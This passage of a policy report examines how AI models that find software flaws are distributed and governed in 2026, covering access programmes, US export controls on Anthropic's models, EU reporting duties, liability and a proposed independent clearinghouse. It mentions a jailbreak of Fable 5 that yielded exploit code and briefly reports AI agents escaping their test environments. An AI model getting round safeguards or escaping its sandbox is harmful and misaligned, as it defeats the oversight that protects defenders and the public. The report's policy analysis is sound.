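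Anthropic still has a conflict of interest. A security firm needs separate approval for each product or service it builds on the restricted models, and Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Security. Even if Anthropic treats every applicant fairly, a firm it rejects may doubt that it did. Publishing how many applications it rejects, and why, would make favouritism easier to detect.

### Small operators and poorer countries

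Most of the organisations that got early access were large, and most of OpenAI's named government partners are rich countries. The programmes' security rules also favour organisations that already have good security. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires login methods that resist phishing, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all Daybreak accounts since September. These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they also exclude some of the small hospitals that most need help.

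Developers can reply that such a hospital benefits more from a repaired product than from a model nobody there has time to run. This argument is strong for shared software like Fernzip, but weaker for software that only one country uses, because its makers may not be on any American company's list. Repairing products also doesn't help with badly configured networks.

OpenAI plans to reach small operators through intermediaries, including security contractors, industry bodies and programmes supported by CISA. One contractor could check the networks of a hundred clinics, which is more realistic than asking each clinic to pass vetting. But a clinic still needs money to hire the contractor, and CISA can't do this work for the whole world.

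The rules for individuals help more people than the early programmes did. An independent researcher or maintainer can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid Claude plan by providing a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym for their own safety may not want to provide these.

Access limits can also exclude whole countries. Anthropic bars Chinese and Russian firms, as Mosk's study explains, and a company in either country might have to share its access with state hackers. But the ban also affects hospitals there that have nothing to do with espionage. Patches to open-source projects partly make up for this, because anyone can use them without having access to the model.

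### When restriction stops helping

By November, anyone, including criminals, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Claude's public models still refused most requests for help with exploits, so defenders who preferred Claude had to apply for access.

Restricting access to closed models still has some value once people can download models that are capable of hacking. Many criminals would rather use a convenient online service than run a large model themselves, and a developer can monitor its own service for attacks. The newest closed models are also stronger than any that can be downloaded. Keeping GPT-6.2 Astra's full hacking ability from the public makes sense even though anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Astra can break into networks that K3.1 Pro probably can't.

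Developers should therefore link the restrictions to what attackers can already download. When an open-weight model matches an older closed one, the developer could offer the older model with far fewer blocks to anyone who passes a basic identity check, while keeping strict vetting for its newest models. Independent tests like AISI's could trigger the looser rules, which would stop a developer from keeping profitable restrictions after they had lost most of their security value. Test results are uncertain, so the developer might wait for two or three tests to agree, but it shouldn't wait for proof that the two models match in every ability.

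The same approach can't work for open weights, because a developer that publishes them too early can't tighten access again. The best argument for publishing is that defenders everywhere get the model permanently. That argument is much stronger for a model that adds little to what attackers can already do than for the first public model able to take over a defended network.

### What developers owe beyond access

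Most people who have to deal with a new model's effects will never be in its access programme, so they at least need some warning. Many people first learned about Mythos from Fortune, because Anthropic had accidentally left details of it in a public database. OpenAI did better with Astra by announcing that the model had reached a dangerous level and delaying its release.

A useful warning would also include roughly how many reports open-source maintainers should expect and when, and when operators will need extra staff for patching. OpenAI proposes that developers also share signs of misuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that a criminal banned by one company can't simply move to the next.

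Developers should report their results carefully too. In October Anthropic said Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. It said the count came from a survey of only some partners and estimated that the true effect was at least five times larger. Outsiders cannot check that multiplier. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic did not update its public list of individual findings between 22 May and about the start of September.

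A developer has to hold back the details of unpatched flaws, but it can publish totals every month. The most useful totals would be how many reports maintainers accepted, how many flaws they patched and how many affected machines got the patch. A developer often can't count the patched machines by itself, so it would need help from its partners and companies that monitor patching.

Finally, developers should help with the repairs. When it launched its Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", even though partners had found many flaws. The programme offers both models and on-site engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. An engineer can help a utility find forgotten controllers and plan repairs around its maintenance schedule. Model access alone won't provide that help. On-site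 help is expensive and can't reach every utility, so Anthropic should publish what its engineers learn in a form that other utilities can use.

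## What governments should require and run

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models it had released three days earlier. Until then, Anthropic had decided who could use its strongest models. Governments can leave such decisions to industry and ask for cooperation, put binding duties on the firms that sell and run software, or control which models developers release. The United States has used both voluntary agreements and sudden controls on releases, while the European Union has relied mostly on binding duties.

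### What the US asks of AI developers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, set up a framework for early government access to powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order rules out using the framework to create compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

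If a developer waits for officials to finish testing the model before giving it to anyone else, the delay shortens the defenders' head start. That head start was about seven months in 2026, so a full 30-day delay would use up a seventh of it. Officials could avoid most of this loss by testing the model while vetted partners begin patching.

In September six companies signed a further agreement with President Trump, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the following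 timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
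| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

These steps may make developers more careful, but none involves reporting or repairing software flaws. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models attackers can download, aren't part of the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

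A developer may also find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Tillipman (2026) points out in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can impose similar conditions through its contracts. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The company said it didn't think this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch in July.

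*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls this licensing in all but name. It adds that the administration reportedly finished the access framework in August but declined to publish it. Critics of the order argued in Just Security that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system with no basis in law. Both views can be right, because a company that fears losing a launch or a contract may never go to court. The secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to prepare, since a power company can't plan around a new model if it doesn't know what might delay the model's release.

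### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and kept its other models available.

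The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). The researchers used the jailbreak to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own product, reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

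On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* put the number at around 100. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in the month. Others, including foreign partners, were still waiting when the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

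Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the withdrawal. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that the signatories called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

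The direct loss was probably smaller than this suggests. Glasswing partners presumably still had Mythos Preview, which was only slightly weaker than Mythos 5. Fable 5 already passed many security questions to an older model, and the public had used it for only three days. The loss of confidence was more serious. A European electricity company that saw an American model become unavailable overnight has good reason to prefer one it can download, even if that model is weaker or comes from China.

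Defenders also gained something. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more ordinary programming work. The company promised officials earlier access to its models and faster warnings about misuse. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do with other tools?
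- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first question. Governments could use such a scale to say in advance which findings would justify withdrawing a model. But developers shouldn't write the scale alone, because it would determine whether they can keep selling their products.

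The legal basis for the June order was also weak. An essay from the Harvard Law Review says export-control law fits the order poorly, partly because the government had withdrawn a rule on model parameters in May 2025. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suspected that it had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model.

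Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law should also require the narrowest order that works. The Amazon bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so the government could have let vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5 while Anthropic repaired those safeguards.

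Government control would be most useful just before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But the US government has little power over what Moonshot publishes in China. It has the most control over closed American models, whose developers can already add safeguards or close accounts after release.

### Reporting duties in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, it requires them to report flaws that attackers are using, including flaws in products they sold before then. NIS2, a directive from 2022, covers operators in sectors such as energy, water and health. EU countries had to write it into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of them to finish. The table compares the EU rules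 with China's.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadlines after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | A flaw in their product that attackers are using | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or workaround |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The same makers | A severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later |
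| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large operators | An incident that seriously disrupts their service or harms others | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| China's 2021 rules | Makers of network products | Any flaw in their product | Two days |

Suppose the maker of an email server containing Fernzip learns at 9 am on 25 March that attackers are breaking into its product. It has until 9 am the next day to warn its national response team and ENISA, which it does by filing one report on a shared platform. If the attack disrupts a large hospital, the hospital reports separately under NIS2. The maker of the hospital's imaging system may have no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act leaves medical devices to other EU rules.

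While the EU was drafting the Act, security researchers objected that early reports would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws. The final version reduces this danger by covering only flaws that attackers have already exploited and by letting national teams delay passing a report on. Early reporting still lets more people know about a flaw before a patch exists, so the first report should contain as little technical detail as possible.

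Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. They will also have to report any flaw they find in an open-source component to its maintainer and share any fix they have written. This should discourage makers from fixing their private copies of Fernzip while leaving the public version vulnerable, though the maintainer will still have to review the reports and fixes.

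The volunteer who wrote Fernzip has no duties under the Act if they publish the code without making a business of it. A foundation that supports software used in commercial products counts as a "steward". It must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, and it must report exploited flaws where it helps develop the software. Regulators can't fine stewards, but they can fine commercial makers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

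From 2027 a maker also can't sell a new product with known exploitable flaws. AI makes this rule much harder to meet, because a careful firm that runs a strong model over its code may find hundreds of flaws. A firm that doesn't look knows of fewer and can ship sooner. The Act requires regular testing, but regulators will have to specify how thorough it must be, or the rule could reward firms for searching badly.

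The EU may also simplify its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed one entry point for reports that companies now file under several laws, and in January 2026 it proposed changes to make NIS2 easier to follow. A single entry point would help because the people filing reports during an attack are often also trying to stop it. But NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, so simpler reporting would not help the small clinics and water companies that lag furthest behind.

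Since 2024, Britain has required makers of consumer devices to say how long they will provide security updates. In November 2025 its government introduced a bill that would extend NIS2-style duties to data centres and outside IT contractors. The US Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the duty depends on detailed rules from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

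AI developers should also have to report incidents. A victim such as Hugging Face can't always tell that a model caused a break-in, so the developer's records may be the only good evidence. After several companies' AI agents escaped their test environments, a director at the legal research group LawAI argued that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Commission could begin enforcing those rules in August 2026.

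### Who pays when software fails

Reporting rules help the government learn about failures but don't compensate the people harmed. Most software licences disclaim nearly all responsibility for damage, so customers usually bear the losses. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would make vendors liable but protect those that follow good security practices. Congress had not passed such a law by the time Biden left office.

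The EU has gone further with a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective monitor can claim compensation from the maker, even if the defect arose because the maker failed to provide a security update. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable if it makes the product defective. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital that loses a month's income still has to rely on its contract or national law.

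US courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm:

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance that skipping it leads to the loss, and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose skipping a code search leaves a 4% chance of an attack that would cost customers $1 million, an expected loss of $40,000. A vendor can reasonably skip the search if human experts would charge $200,000 for it, but is negligent to skip it if a model can do the same search for $20,000. AI attackers also make an attack more likely, which raises the expected loss and gives vendors more reason to search. Under a rule like this, the standard of care would rise as models improved, without new legislation.

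A strong objection to making vendors liable for every flaw is that nobody can ship flawless software, and next year's AI models will find flaws that this year's missed. Such liability would bankrupt small vendors or drive them out of the market, and large ones would raise their prices. Vendors might also stop sharing what they find if every report could become evidence in court.

A law could handle this by protecting vendors that meet a published standard. The standard might require vendors to search for flaws with a current model before each release, repair serious ones promptly and set a clear end date for support. It would need updating at least once a year, because a search that was thorough in early 2026 might be negligent by December. Regulators would also have to make sure small vendors could get a suitable model, or the rule would punish them for not using tools that AI developers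 had refused to give them.

### Numbers, warnings and visits

Some services need public money because everyone benefits whether they pay or not. The CVE list nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment for 11 months. Some of the programme's board members announced a non-profit foundation to make it more independent, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database a month later.

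A second database is a useful backup, but separate numbering systems would bring back the confusion that the CVE list was meant to end. A hospital might patch a flaw named by its American supplier without realising that a European notice described the same one. Several governments and large software firms could contribute to a fund that pays for the list for five years at a time, so that no single agency could end the list by missing a deadline.

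CISA itself has become less dependable. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In October 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee its work on software flaws, was preparing to leave (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). A month later the agency still had only an acting chief, whose memo on new priorities is covered in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), testimony to two House subcommittees, a former official urged Congress to "shore up our institutions".

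Warnings are among the cheapest services such an agency can provide. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices to organisations whose internet-facing machines had flaws that ransomware gangs were known to use. By its count, the owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the machines. That is a good result for unsolicited emails, but it left about half of the machines exposed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a similar free service for organisations that sign up. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which lets it draw on secret information but may make some researchers hesitate to tell it about unpatched flaws. ENISA collects reports and supports national teams, which do most of the direct work with victims.

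The half that don't act on a warning often need someone to help them. The June order directed CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including strong AI models where appropriate. But on grants, it called for finding money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are already being found faster than they are fixed, so the same money would do more good paying people to install patches and separate networks.

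OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities "hands-on support" as well as AI. OpenAI would gain customers if governments followed its advice, but it is right that these organizations need help from people too. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If an engineer spent one week at each, the visits would take about 1,100 working years and cost about $160 million at $150,000 a year. A government could afford that but would struggle to find 1,100 people who understand both pump controllers and security. It should start training them now and send the first ones to the utilities that serve the most people.

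### Sharing warnings with rivals

China's 2021 rules require software makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how these flaw reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

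In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer privately reported a critical flaw to the maintainers of Log4j, a logging component in a vast number of Java programs. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then punished Alibaba for not promptly telling the ministry as well, suspending a partnership with the company's cloud business for six months.

This makes it risky to include Chinese companies in an embargo. If Fernzip's maintainers warn a Chinese company that uses the library in its network equipment, the company may have to tell the state two days later. If they don't warn it, hospitals that use its equipment, including those outside China, get no time to prepare. Warning such companies a day or two before the patch is released is a reasonable compromise, since it leaves little time for anyone to misuse the information.

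Western governments also have an interest in keeping some flaws secret. The US and Britain each have a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw their agencies have found or keep it for spying. But neither country requires companies to report every flaw they learn about to the government, and the EU requires them to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it.

Two proposals from November 2026 are meant to widen cooperation. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious AI incidents. The agreement has no deadlines, and the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control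 of AI, whose proposed scope includes disclosing risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Because China and the US both belong to the G20, Britain has a better chance of bringing them into the same discussion, but it hasn't yet secured agreement from either.

Rival governments can already share finished patches, because open-source projects publish them to everyone. They could probably agree to report accidents in which an AI agent breaks into foreign systems without instructions, since each government would want to know that the other hadn't ordered an attack. They could send these reports through a UN directory of national contacts set up in 2024. Sharing unpatched flaws is far less realistic. In 2015 a UN group that included American, Chinese and Russian experts agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities,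 but in 2021 China adopted a rule requiring software makers to report flaws to its government within two days of learning about them.

### Anthropic's proposal for an independent body

In April, Anthropic proposed a body with public and private members but didn't specify who would run or pay for it. The same month, OpenAI proposed instead that governments should lead a real-time coordination hub and use their existing channels for sharing threat information and responding to attacks.

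The US government chose something closer to OpenAI's idea. In July it opened Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The clearinghouse is meant to reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders what to fix first, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Record reported that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, helped build the system that receives reports.

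In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch. *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear at launch how companies would join. The order also gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, so a maintainer in Germany might reasonably wonder whether the agency will help fix a reported flaw or exploit it.

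Gold Eagle also relies on a temporary 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. The law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that its latest extension ran only to 30 September 2026. Companies need protection that lasts longer than a few months before they will build their reporting around it.

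Each existing organisation does part of the job:

| Organisation | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Experience in coordinating disclosure among many firms | Money to pay for repairs |
| CVE programme | One name for each flaw | Staff to check or fix flaws, and secure funding |
| Gold Eagle | Government intelligence and a central place for reports | Distance from agencies that hack, and trust abroad |
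| ENISA | Reports that EU law requires | Authority outside the EU |
| Alpha-Omega | Money for open-source projects | A view of every developer's unpatched findings |

An independent body could see what flaws Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all about to report to the same volunteer, ask them to slow down and pay someone to help, which no organisation in the table can do. It could also hear appeals from defenders whom developers had refused access, and publish repair figures that didn't come from the companies selling the models. It couldn't force a vendor to write a patch or a hospital to install one, so laws such as the EU's would still be needed alongside it.

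Maintainers would have the most reason to trust the body if they held a large share of the seats on its board and if intelligence agencies had no access to unpatched flaws. AI developers could pay most of the cost through a fee based on how many reports they send, which would encourage them to check their findings first. Several governments could pay the rest, with none contributing enough to control the body. Chinese companies would probably stay outside, since anything they learned might go to the state, but the body could still send them finished patches.

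The body's greatest danger would be theft of its files. A thief who copied the details of every reported but unpatched flaw would have enough material for years of attacks. The body could leave the details with each project and keep only a list of which parts of which programs have open reports. But even that list could help a thief find the flaws. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night after hearing only that something was wrong.

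The body should therefore start with the smallest useful job, stopping duplicate reports. A verified researcher who had already found a flaw could submit its exact location and learn only whether someone else had reported it. The system could limit how many queries each person makes, so that nobody could use it to search for flaws. Curl or OpenSSL could try this for a few months to see whether it saves their maintainers time.
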